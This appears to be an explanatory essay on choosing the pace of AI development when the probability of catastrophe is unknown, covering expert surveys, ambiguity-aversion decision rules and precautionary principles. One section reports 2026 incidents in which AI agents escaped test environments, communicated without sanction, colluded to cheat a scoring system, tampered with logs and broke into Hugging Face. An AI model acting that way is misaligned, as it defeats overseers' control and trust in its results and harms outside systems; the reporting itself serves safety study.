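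The range of opinions in a survey may differ from the range that the evidence supports, however, because everyone surveyed could be wrong in the same direction. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and against one separately. He gives the example of a person who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, she might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But she has seen a star on only one of the six sides, so her "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents what she doesn't know about the die.

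An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence both ways, with three times as much against a catastrophe as for it, or almost no evidence, divided in the same proportion. Lohn's figures for the second case are 0.1% for belief in a catastrophe and 99.7% for its plausibility. He thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance, which would put it close to the second case. But his method doesn't measure that ignorance, and he admits that experts would be guessing at these figures too.

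*Pure* uncertainty still seems too strong a description. The experts on the 2026 panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Those figures may be wrong, but hardly anyone would find 90% as reasonable, so the uncertainty over a few years is loosely bounded. By the end of the century, the range is so wide that it rules out very little, and the uncertainty is deep in the sense that experts disagree even about which comparisons to use.

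Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody has yet imagined many of the harms AI could do. If they are right, we are ignorant of some of the possible harms as well as their odds. Drug regulators rarely have this problem. They may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams of writers regularly invent detailed disaster scenarios and that insurers independently estimate the odds and losses. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

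Unimagined harms are a serious problem for insurers, who need to know what they are covering, but less of a problem for deciding how fast to develop AI. A person can count "AI kills a tenth of humanity in some way nobody has thought of" as "dangerous" without knowing how it would happen, though she then has even less idea what *p* should be.

### "We cannot know" and "it will be fine"

People who agree that the odds are unknown can still disagree about what to do. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that "we should take the plunge" and go ahead with AI. He wrote that nobody can foresee its results, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He considered every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. In his view, people grow gloomier the longer they discuss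 such a future, because it is easier to describe how things might be destroyed than how they might hold together. Cowen also argued that the recent decades of American safety and slow technological change were ending anyway, so things could not stay as they were. AI at least promised great benefits, and waiting might give China the lead.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would not be reassured by having no idea what it would do.

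He then considered ways to rescue Cowen's argument. One is to appeal to history. About a hundred major inventions have appeared since the start of farming, and none has wiped out humanity. But he could answer that a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier one has died out each time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%, and neither is obviously the right one. Another way is to count scenarios. If the aliens might be traders, missionaries, scientists or any of a hundred other things, and only one of these would kill everybody, the risk looks like 1%. But adding another hundred harmless scenarios to the list would halve that estimate.

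Alexander is right about the fallacy, but his own numbers are also hard to justify. He put the chance of extinction at 33%, and nothing in the starship story supports that figure over 3%. He also said that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, which again applies the principle of insufficient reason, this time to two possibilities instead of a hundred.

His reply addresses Cowen's inference from uncertainty to safety, but not Cowen's further point that slowing down also has unknown consequences. Uncertainty about both options gives neither an automatic advantage. Cowen's case for going ahead therefore depended on his view that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of forecast he said nobody could make.

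"We cannot know" also doesn't imply that AI will be a disaster. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* noted that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. In the pace example, an optimist whose estimate of the danger rises from 0.1% to 5% should switch from fast to slow, while a pessimist whose estimate falls from 60% to 30% should still go slow. This is because going fast gains only 20 points if AI is safe and loses 800 if it is dangerous. These stakes are invented, and someone who thinks slowing AI would lose far more than 20 points could reach the opposite conclusion.

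### Why vague risks stay worrying

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel explains how a lack of clear evidence can keep a risk looking large even to a perfectly rational person. He supposes that somebody hears of several possible threats to humanity's survival and gives each a 10% chance of being a major one. A full investigation of any one threat would then have a 90% chance of reassuring her. Climate change is comparatively easy to investigate because scientists have tested models and records of past temperatures. The danger from AI is much harder to investigate because people have to rely on rough analogies and on the behaviour of systems unlike the ones they fear. After a while she will probably worry less about the threats she could investigate and as much as ever about AI.

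She has made no mistake. She thinks more evidence would probably reassure her, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it would alarm her badly, and these possibilities average out to 10%. She can't lower her estimate now because of reassurance she hasn't yet received. Her concern about AI doesn't depend on a dislike of ambiguity, since she is using her probabilities as Savage would recommend.

But much depends on the starting figure. A commenter replied that 10% is far too high for a threat that merely sounds plausible. Out of 100 such threats, he expected to end up at about 1% for 99 of them. Even if the remaining one were certain to kill everybody, the average would be about 2%, so he argued that his starting figure should be no more than that. In the pace example, 2% favours going fast and 10% favours going slow, so a disagreement about the starting figure could decide the policy.

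### What the break-ins of 2026 reveal

More direct evidence came in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments took part in unsanctioned communication. Within four hours, the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

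According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says Anthropic has described similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR itself has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

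The incidents show that AI agents can get out of a test environment and break into other people's systems without anyone asking them to, but not that the agents wanted to escape human control. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR wants investigators to find out what motives lay behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Cheating on a test is very different from killing a tenth of humanity, but many of the more worried researchers had predicted that an AI would ignore limits in order to finish a task.

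Sceptics in the 2023 study had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. How far these incidents should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely they were in a world where AI is dangerous than in one where it is safe. If everyone agreed that they were twice as likely, then by Bayes' rule a sceptic at 0.12% should move to 0.24%, and a concerned person at 20% should move to 33%. Both would be more worried, but they would be further apart in percentage points. The factor of two is itself a guess, because nobody can compare how often break-ins happen in safe and dangerous worlds.

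## What do rules for unknown probabilities say about slowing AI?

Someone who cannot settle on a probability of catastrophe still has to choose a pace for AI development. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making decisions with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the pace example, the main rules favour going slow when the range is as wide as the range of estimates from people who study AI. They disagree when the range is narrow, or when stopping AI is a third option.

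### What moves the threshold

Going fast is worth 100 − 1,100*p* and going slow is worth 80 − 280*p*, so going slow is better once *p*, the probability that AI is dangerous, is above about 2.4%. This threshold depends on two differences. If AI is safe, going fast gains some amount *G* over going slow, here 20 points. If AI is dangerous, going slow saves some amount *L*, here 800 points. Going slow has the higher expected utility when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which is the same as

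*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With the original payoffs this is 20/820. The payoffs are only illustrative, and different ones can move the threshold a long way.

| Change to the pace example | *G* | *L* | Go slow if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| Fast pays −10,000 if AI is dangerous | 20 | 9,800 | 0.2% |
| Slow pays 50 if AI is safe | 50 | 800 | 5.9% |
| Slow pays 0 if AI is safe | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
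| Slow pays −900 if AI is dangerous | 20 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Slow pays −1,000 if AI is dangerous | 20 | 0 | (never) |

A person who counts extinction as the loss of all future generations might choose −10,000. She should then go slow even at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament. Someone who expects a slowdown to delay a disaster by a year or two but not make it much less likely might choose −900, and should go fast even at 10%. So two people who agree about *p* can still disagree about AI's pace, because they disagree about what people would lose from a slowdown or how much it would protect them.

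Now suppose the original payoffs are right but *p* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, roughly the gap that remained between the median sceptic and the median concerned participant after the eight-week discussion in 2023. The value of going fast then ranges from 98.9 down to −120, and the value of going slow from 79.7 down to 24.

### The worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, the simplest of the rules, in the 1940s. It ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for going fast and −200 for going slow, so maximin favours going slow.

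Ignoring probabilities makes maximin crude. *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) gives the example of two urns of 100 balls, one with 99 black balls and the other with one. A follower of maximin who wants to bet on black doesn't care which urn she uses, since she could lose with either.

Maxmin expected utility has a confusingly similar name but does use probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler set it out in 1989:

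value of an option = its lowest expected utility for any *p* in the range

Both paces do worst when *p* is 20%. Going fast is then worth −120 and going slow is worth 24, so this rule also favours going slow.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms, as Savage had done with expected utility. The standard theory includes an independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of them is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is equally good whatever happens. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. Their theory therefore lets a person prefer Raiffa's coin toss to a bet on either colour from the unknown urn.

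Fast and slow development don't offset each other the way bets on red and black do. Under the rule, the person evaluates both at *p* = 20%, so she chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser who believed *p* was 20% would. Etner and colleagues note that a single choice isn't enough to tell the two kinds of people apart.

A government that follows maxmin expected utility has to compare whole policies, because it may turn down safety measures if it considers them one at a time. This can happen when a measure helps only if AI is dangerous. Suppose that preparing to shut down an escaped system subtracts 1 point in every case and adds 50 points if AI is dangerous. Considered alone, the measure is worth −1 + 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of danger. Its value is lowest when *p* is lowest, at 0.1%, where it is worth −0.95, so the government would reject it. But adding the measure to the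 fast pace raises that policy's lowest value from −120 to −111, so the government would accept it.

### Between the best and the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought that people might reasonably consider the best case as well. In his rule, from 1951, a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1 is the weight a person gives to the worst outcome, and the rest goes to the best one:

value of an option = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

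Going fast is then worth 100 − 1,100α and going slow 80 − 280α, so she should go slow if she gives the worst outcome more than 2.4% of the weight. These formulas are the expected utility formulas with α in place of *p*, because there are only two possibilities and "dangerous" is the worse one for both paces. Her degree of pessimism takes the place of the probability, but nothing about AI determines how pessimistic she should be.

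Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed a version in 2004 that uses a range of probabilities:

value of an option = α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility

When *p* runs from 0.1% to 20%, going fast is worth 98.9 − 218.9α and going slow is worth 79.7 − 55.7α. Going slow is better once α is above about 12%. With equal weight on both ends, going slow is worth 51.9 and going fast is worth −10.6. A person has to be very hopeful to choose the fast pace under this rule, but the rule gives no reason to consider such hope unreasonable.

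The rule is also less well founded than maxmin expected utility. Machina and Siniscalchi report that the 2004 axioms hold only when α is 0 or 1, so they don't justify any of the weights in between. Other economists have since found axioms that justify those weights, but these axioms are for experiments that somebody can repeat indefinitely.

### Regret

Savage also proposed a rule, now called minimax regret, for choosing without probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done. A person following the rule chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

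If *p* is 20%, going slow is worth 24 and going fast −120, so the regret from going fast is 144. If *p* is 0.1%, going fast is better, and the regret from going slow is about 19. These are the greatest regrets for each option in the range, so the rule favours going slow.

Minimax regret sounds as cautious as the worst-case rules but isn't. With only two options, it agrees with expected utility at the midpoint of the range. Here the midpoint is about 10%, well above the threshold. But suppose that *p* is somewhere between 0 and 4%, with a midpoint of 2%. The rules then disagree:

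| Rule | *p* from 0.1% to 20% | *p* from 0 to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Slow (−200 against −1,000) | Slow (−200 against −1,000) |
| Maxmin expected utility | Slow (24 against −120) | Slow (68.8 against 56) |
| Equal weight on lowest and highest expected utility | Slow (51.9 against −10.6) | Fast (78 against 74.4) |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | Slow (19.2 against 144) | Fast (12.8 against 20) |

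The rules can also differ on *how much* to slow down. Suppose a government could stop AI development completely, and that stopping has a value of 55 whether or not AI would have been dangerous. Maxmin expected utility now favours stopping, since 55 is better than the minimum of 24 for going slow. The weighted rule favours stopping over going slow only if α is above about 44%. Minimax regret favours going slow, because its greatest regret is 31, compared with 43.9 for stopping and 175 for going fast.

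Under minimax regret, removing an option that was already rejected can change the choice. If a law rules out going fast, the greatest regret from stopping falls to 24.7, because the best alternative is now the slow pace. The greatest regret from going slow stays at 31, so the rule switches from going slow to stopping. It is hard to defend a government halting AI only because it can no longer choose a pace it had already rejected, so minimax regret supports a slow pace less strongly than the table suggests.

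### When some probabilities are more believable than others

The rules so far pay no attention to how believable each probability is. A person may think 20% barely credible or entirely likely, and as long as it is in her range, maxmin expected utility gives her the same advice. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that lets her give each probability a weight. She works out an option's expected utility at each value of *p*, applies a function φ (phi) to it, and averages the results:

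value of an option = sum of (weight of *p*) × φ(expected utility at *p*)

The shape of φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as expected utility at her average *p*. If φ curves so that a fall in expected utility matters more than an equal rise, she is averse to ambiguity. Economists represent risk aversion in much the same way, with a curved utility function for money.

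Suppose she gives a weight of 0.85 to *p* being 0.1% and 0.15 to its being 10%. Her average for *p* is then about 1.6%, which is below the threshold, so going fast has the higher expected utility (82.6, against 75.6 for going slowly).

Now let φ(*u*) = −exp(−0.02*u*), a standard form of ambiguity aversion.

1. Going fast is worth 98.9 if *p* is 0.1% and −10 if it is 10%. Applying φ gives −0.138 and −1.221, and the weighted average is −0.301.
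2. Going slow is worth 79.7 or 52. Applying φ gives −0.203 and −0.353, and the weighted average is −0.226.
3. To return to the original scale, she finds the certain utility that has the same φ as each average. This certainty equivalent is 60.1 for going fast and 74.5 for going slow.

She therefore goes slow, though her average probability hasn't changed. Her dislike of ambiguity lowers her rating of the fast pace by more than 22 points and of the slow pace by only about one, because the value of going fast depends much more on which probability is right.

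The number 0.02 sets how averse she is, and a smaller number can change the answer.

| Number in φ | Certainty equivalent, fast | Certainty equivalent, slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no aversion) | 82.6 | 75.6 | Fast |
| 0.005 | 78.3 | 75.3 | Fast |
| 0.01 | 73.0 | 75.0 | Slow |
| 0.02 | 60.1 | 74.5 | Slow |
| Without limit | −10 | 52 | Slow |

The switch comes when ambiguity aversion is about 0.008. If two equally trustworthy experts gave probabilities that made a policy worth 0 and 100 respectively, someone without ambiguity aversion would value it at 50. Someone with an aversion of 0.008 would value it at about 40, and someone with an aversion of 0.02 at about 28. So a moderate dislike of ambiguity is enough to change the pace in this example, but a slight one isn't.

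A critic could ask why a person who can give weights to probabilities doesn't simply average them. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that her two kinds of information may not be equally good. Her 15% weight on the gloomier figure is a guess about which expert to believe, and she may want to treat it more cautiously than a 15% chance in a lottery. This reasonably describes someone who has read the surveys about AI, but it doesn't prove that she ought to be more cautious. Savage would have told her to treat both chances alike.

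The weights are also hard to determine. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that a person's ordinary choices don't generally reveal both her weights and her φ. One way to find them is to watch her bet on which probability is correct. An experimenter can settle a bet about an urn by opening it, but nobody can settle a bet about *p* by inspecting AI. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the rule a newer foundation and studied the special case in which the chooser believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief is plausible for rainfall or car accidents, but much less plausible for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

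### Whose choice does ambiguity aversion change?

In the pace example, ambiguity aversion makes a person act as if AI were more dangerous than her best estimate implies. If that estimate is above the 2.4% threshold, expected utility is reason enough for her to go slow. Ambiguity aversion can change her choice only if her best estimate is below the threshold and she also takes seriously some figure above it.

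The argument from unknown odds therefore makes little difference to the people most worried about AI, such as the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, who would all go slow even without it. It matters most to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely but aren't confident of that. Someone sure that *p* is below 2.4% can also ignore it, because she should go fast under every rule that takes *p* into account.

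In the 2023 discussion, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. Suppose the sceptic thinks the 20% figure might be right. If she maximises expected utility, she should go slow once she gives that figure more than about a 12% chance of being right. In the smooth model, the threshold falls to 4% with an ambiguity aversion of 0.008, and to about 0.6% with an aversion of 0.02. Under maxmin expected utility, she should go slow as soon as she includes 20% in her range of probabilities.

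This argument favors caution strongly, perhaps too strongly. Someone who is more than 99% confident in her low estimate may well wonder why the remaining chance of less than 1% should decide the matter. Part of the reason is that the payoffs are so unequal. If *p* really is 20%, going fast is worse by 144 points. But the argument also assumes that slowing down has no serious dangers.

### Is the range arbitrary?

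Any rule that uses a range of probabilities is open to the complaint that the ends of the range are arbitrary. This is less serious for maxmin expected utility than it looks, because the lower end has no effect on the choice between fast and slow, and the upper end matters only if it could be on either side of 2.4%. A person whose range stops at 5% and one whose range stops at 50% both go slow. They need to agree only that some figure above 2.4% is reasonable.

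But this makes the cautious answer easy to reach. An advocate of slowing down only has to show that 20% belongs in the range, not that it is more plausible than 1%. Etner and colleagues describe one way to build a range, which economists call ε-contamination. It starts with a best estimate and allows some chance that the estimate is worthless and anything could be true. If the best estimate is 1% and the chance that it is worthless is 2%, *p* can be as high as 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or just under 3%, which is enough for maxmin expected utility to favour going slow. Hardly anyone could claim less than a 2% chance of being badly wrong about AI. The rule needs some standard of evidence for including a probability in the range, but it doesn't supply one.

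Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory doesn't supply the range either. It shows that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses *as if* she had a certain range, which an observer can work out from her choices. A range found this way describes her caution but can't justify it. It would be circular to say she goes slow because her range includes 20% if the only evidence for that range is that she goes slow.

Klibanoff and colleagues make the related criticism that the rule doesn't distinguish between worse information and a stronger dislike of ambiguity, since either could give one person a wider range than another. The weighted rule has the same problem. A person with a range of 0.1% to 20% who puts three-quarters of the weight on the worst case will make the same choices, in any bet on whether AI is dangerous, as a person with a range of 5.1% to 15% who puts all the weight on it. The first seems less informed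 and the second more pessimistic, but nobody could tell them apart by their choices.

Some later theories try to separate evidence from attitude. In one by Thibault Gajdos and colleagues, which Etner and colleagues explain, outside evidence sets the range of probabilities, and a separate number measures how far a person leans from the centre of the range towards the worst case. Even for someone who doesn't lean at all, the answer can depend on the scale used to find the centre. If the evidence supports 0.1% to 20%, the centre is about 10% on an ordinary scale, which favours going slow, but about 1.4% on a scale of orders of magnitude, which favours going fast.

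No rule removes the arbitrariness completely. The best reply to the complaint is to try several defensible ranges and see whether the choice changes. With the original payoffs, the choice under maxmin expected utility stays the same as long as the range includes 3%, the AI experts' median estimate in 2022. It would change for someone who had good reason to dismiss every estimate above 2.4%, and the argument with her should be about that reason.

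### Does worst-case thinking imply infinite risk aversion?

The best-known attack on maximin came from economists who disagreed with the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people choosing their society's principles without knowing their own place in it would use maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that she would have to fly to. Under maximin, she must stay in New York because dying in a plane crash is worse than having a poor job, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

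Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, called concern with the worst outcome "an extreme form of risk aversion". Economists often go further and call it infinite risk aversion, because a person whose dislike of risk grows without limit ends up comparing only the worst outcomes. Arrow also noted that utilities can already include a person's dislike of risk. If the −1,000 in the pace example already reflects people's dread of catastrophe, a rule that considers only the worst outcome counts that dread twice.

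This objection succeeds against maximin. Under maximin, humanity should go slow even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or even if fast AI would cure every disease in the likely event that it was safe. Nobody should use maximin to choose the pace of AI when there is any evidence about the odds.

Maxmin expected utility doesn't have these consequences. Suppose the New York job is worth 10, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000, and the traveller thinks the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million. Even at one in a million, flying has an expected value of about 99, so she takes the plane. The rule's recommendation also depends on the benefits of AI. If going fast were worth 300 instead of 100 when AI is safe, its expected value at a 20% chance of danger would be 40, against 24 for going slow. Maxmin expected utility would then favour going fast, while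 maximin would still favour going slow.

The objection also confuses aversion to risk with aversion to ambiguity. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility treats known odds just as expected utility theory does, because her range of probabilities is then a single number. If she is told that *p* is exactly 2%, she goes fast. According to Klibanoff and colleagues, her rule is the limit of their own as aversion to ambiguity, not risk, becomes infinite.

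Infinite ambiguity aversion is still an extreme attitude. Suppose someone who follows the rule comes to think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the right figure is 20%, and that otherwise it is 0.1%. As long as 20% stays in her range, going fast is still worth −120 to her. This is close to Harsanyi's main complaint about maximin, that it lets a very unlikely possibility determine the choice. A defender can say that she should remove 20% from the range, but then she needs a cut-off, and a tiny change in her confidence could reverse her choice.

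Worst-case rules are easiest to defend when a person has no idea which possibilities are more likely. Etner and colleagues cite a result by Michèle Cohen and Jean-Yves Jaffray that under complete ignorance, a rational chooser can consider little besides the best and worst outcomes. But most people who think about AI find some estimates more credible than others, even if they can't say exactly how much more, so a rule that weights the estimates suits them better than one that uses only the worst estimate.

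Harsanyi proposed testing rules on the cases where they disagree with expected utility, and expected the alternative to look foolish every time. In the smooth example, where the average *p* is 1.6%, going fast is worth 82.6 points and going slow 75.6, so a person who goes slow gives up 7 points by her own best estimate. But if the gloomier figure of 10% is right, going slow leaves her 62 points better off. Her choice seems much less foolish than turning down a good job to avoid a short flight.

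## When does a precautionary principle apply to AI?

The rules for choosing with a range of probabilities came mostly from economists and statisticians. Environmental lawyers faced the same problem and developed the precautionary principle, largely because regulators had so often waited too long for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger until there was proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

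People who apply the precautionary principle to AI may mean that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, that uncertainty is a reason to act, or that developers must prove their systems safe before going ahead. A government could accept the first and mildest version without slowing AI at all.

### Three versions of the principle

Governments adopted the mildest version of the precautionary principle at a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. They declared that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

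Under a precautionary principle, a lack of proof that AI is dangerous does not justify governments leaving it alone. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a similar argument. It supports efforts to understand the risks better, but warns that people could misuse calls for more evidence to confuse the debate and delay regulation. A government can agree with this and still let AI development go fast because it expects large benefits or doubts that slowing down would help.

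A stronger version treats uncertainty about a grave threat as a reason to act. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, to define the principle. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect.

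The mild version of the precautionary principle rejects uncertainty as a reason for inaction. It doesn't supply a reason to act, though it is easy to slide from it to the stronger version, which does. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that a lack of scientific certainty "cannot justify regulatory inaction" on AI, and that states therefore have a duty under international law to regulate it. Their reason for acting has to come from the right to life, which human rights law obliges states to protect. Even a duty to regulate AI wouldn't necessarily require states to slow it down.

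The stronger version also leaves open how much to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the economist Alan Randall's general form of it: if there is evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T*, use a remedy more potent than *R*. Someone who wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents and someone who wants to ban the most advanced systems can both accept this, because they can choose different values for *E*, *T* and *R*. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a government should choose the least costly precaution that the principle consistently supports. Under that rule, an advocate of a ban would have to explain why reporting isn't enough.

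The strictest version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. The best-known example for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The demand for public buy-in goes beyond precaution, because governments that adopted it would keep superintelligence illegal for as long as the public didn't want it, even if every scientist considered it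 safe.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that is stricter in one respect. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states that "no person or entity may develop or deploy Superintelligent AI systems". This ban would be permanent, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so no proof of safety could lift it. Other advanced AI would face only a pause, until a new federal agency had set up "clear rules and model review processes". After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before public release. That part of the bill reverses the burden of proof in the ordinary sense, much as drug regulation does. Cappelletti gives the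 bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### What would a developer have to prove?

Under a reversed burden of proof, developers have to show that their product meets some agreed standard of safety, whereas previously their opponents had to show harm to some agreed standard. How much developers must prove depends on the standard chosen. Critics often take the reversal to require proof of absolute safety, which nobody could give, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception.

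In the pace example, going fast is the better choice when *p*, the probability that AI is dangerous, is below 2.4%, so that threshold is a natural standard. Suppose whoever bears the burden has to rule out every reasonable estimate on the wrong side of it.

| Reasonable range for *p* | Critics must prove danger | Developers must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | Fast | Fast |
| 0.1% to 20% | Fast | Slow |
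| 5% to 60% | Slow | Slow |

When the range is 0.1% to 20%, neither side can prove its case, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Developers who must prove safety to this standard face the same demand as under maxmin expected utility, which also favours the fast pace only if the whole range is below 2.4%. A "broad scientific consensus" on safety would be a little easier to reach, because a few dissenters wouldn't prevent it. But expert estimates are now so far apart that requiring such a consensus would keep the prohibition in place for a long time.

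Reversing the burden of proof has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on any theory of choice. A company that has to show its system is safe has a reason to study the dangers, but it may prefer not to study them if it can sell the system until somebody proves it harmful.

### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Putting the burden of proof on developers favours caution, but it doesn't explain why we should be cautious when neither side can prove its case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to explain this in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from Rawls, who had defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, only for special circumstances. Gardiner illustrated these circumstances with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of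 the odds, most people would take the second option and wouldn't feel they had given up much.

Rawls and Gardiner think that maximin is reasonable when three conditions hold together:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes that people can hardly accept.
3. People care little about the gains they might miss by playing safe.

Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic.

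The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to grant for AI. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) suggests that nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he thinks that complete ignorance of the odds is rare, and that maximin can demand too much when people know at least that the odds are low. If experts could show that the chance of a catastrophe was between 0.02% and 0.05%, not knowing the exact figure would be a poor reason to ignore how small it was. AI comes closer to meeting the condition of lacking reliable probabilities over the rest of the century than over the next few years, for which even worried experts put the chance of catastrophe fairly low.

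Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but Gardiner's argument also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable outcome. In the pace example, the worst result of going slow is −200, which is bad but presumably bearable. If slower development could also end in extinction, perhaps because a less careful developer built the AI first, neither pace would guarantee an acceptable outcome. The case for maximin would then be much weaker, even if going slow were still the better choice.

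### How realistic must the threat be?

A precautionary principle has to be limited to realistic threats, or anyone could block a new technology by inventing a horrible consequence. But it is hard to decide which threats are realistic without using probabilities, and the principle is meant for cases where those are unknown. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a widely held view that precautionary regulation may be justified when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, but "nontrivial" is about as vague as "realistic".

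The philosopher David Resnik tests whether a threat is plausible by looking for scientific arguments, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a coherent explanation of how the harm would happen. Losing control of AI meets this test fairly well. Researchers can explain how it might happen, and in 2026 AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. There is no precedent for the later steps, in which an AI disempowers or kills people trying to stop it.

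But Resnik allows that a plausible threat can be almost impossible. That standard is too loose for a rule as strict as maximin. Harsanyi's plane crash is a plausible threat, but it is still a bad reason to turn down the job in Chicago.

A rough minimum probability would work better, and a person can apply one without knowing the odds. She may be sure that *p* is above one in a million without knowing whether it is 1% or 20%. People would still have to agree on the minimum. If it were one in a thousand, at least three-quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament would consider extinction by AI realistic. The median sceptic in the 2023 discussion put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, just above that minimum.

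### Who cares little for the gains?

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Even people who want to prohibit superintelligence think AI could do a great deal of good. The Future of Life Institute introduces the Statement by acknowledging that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and Roll Call reports that Casar was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

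One reply is that the gains will come from AI tools and the danger from superintelligence, so people can have one without the other. If so, a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little and come close to meeting Gardiner's condition. But a law has to draw a line between the two. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that the Sanders bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the ban would take away tools people already use.

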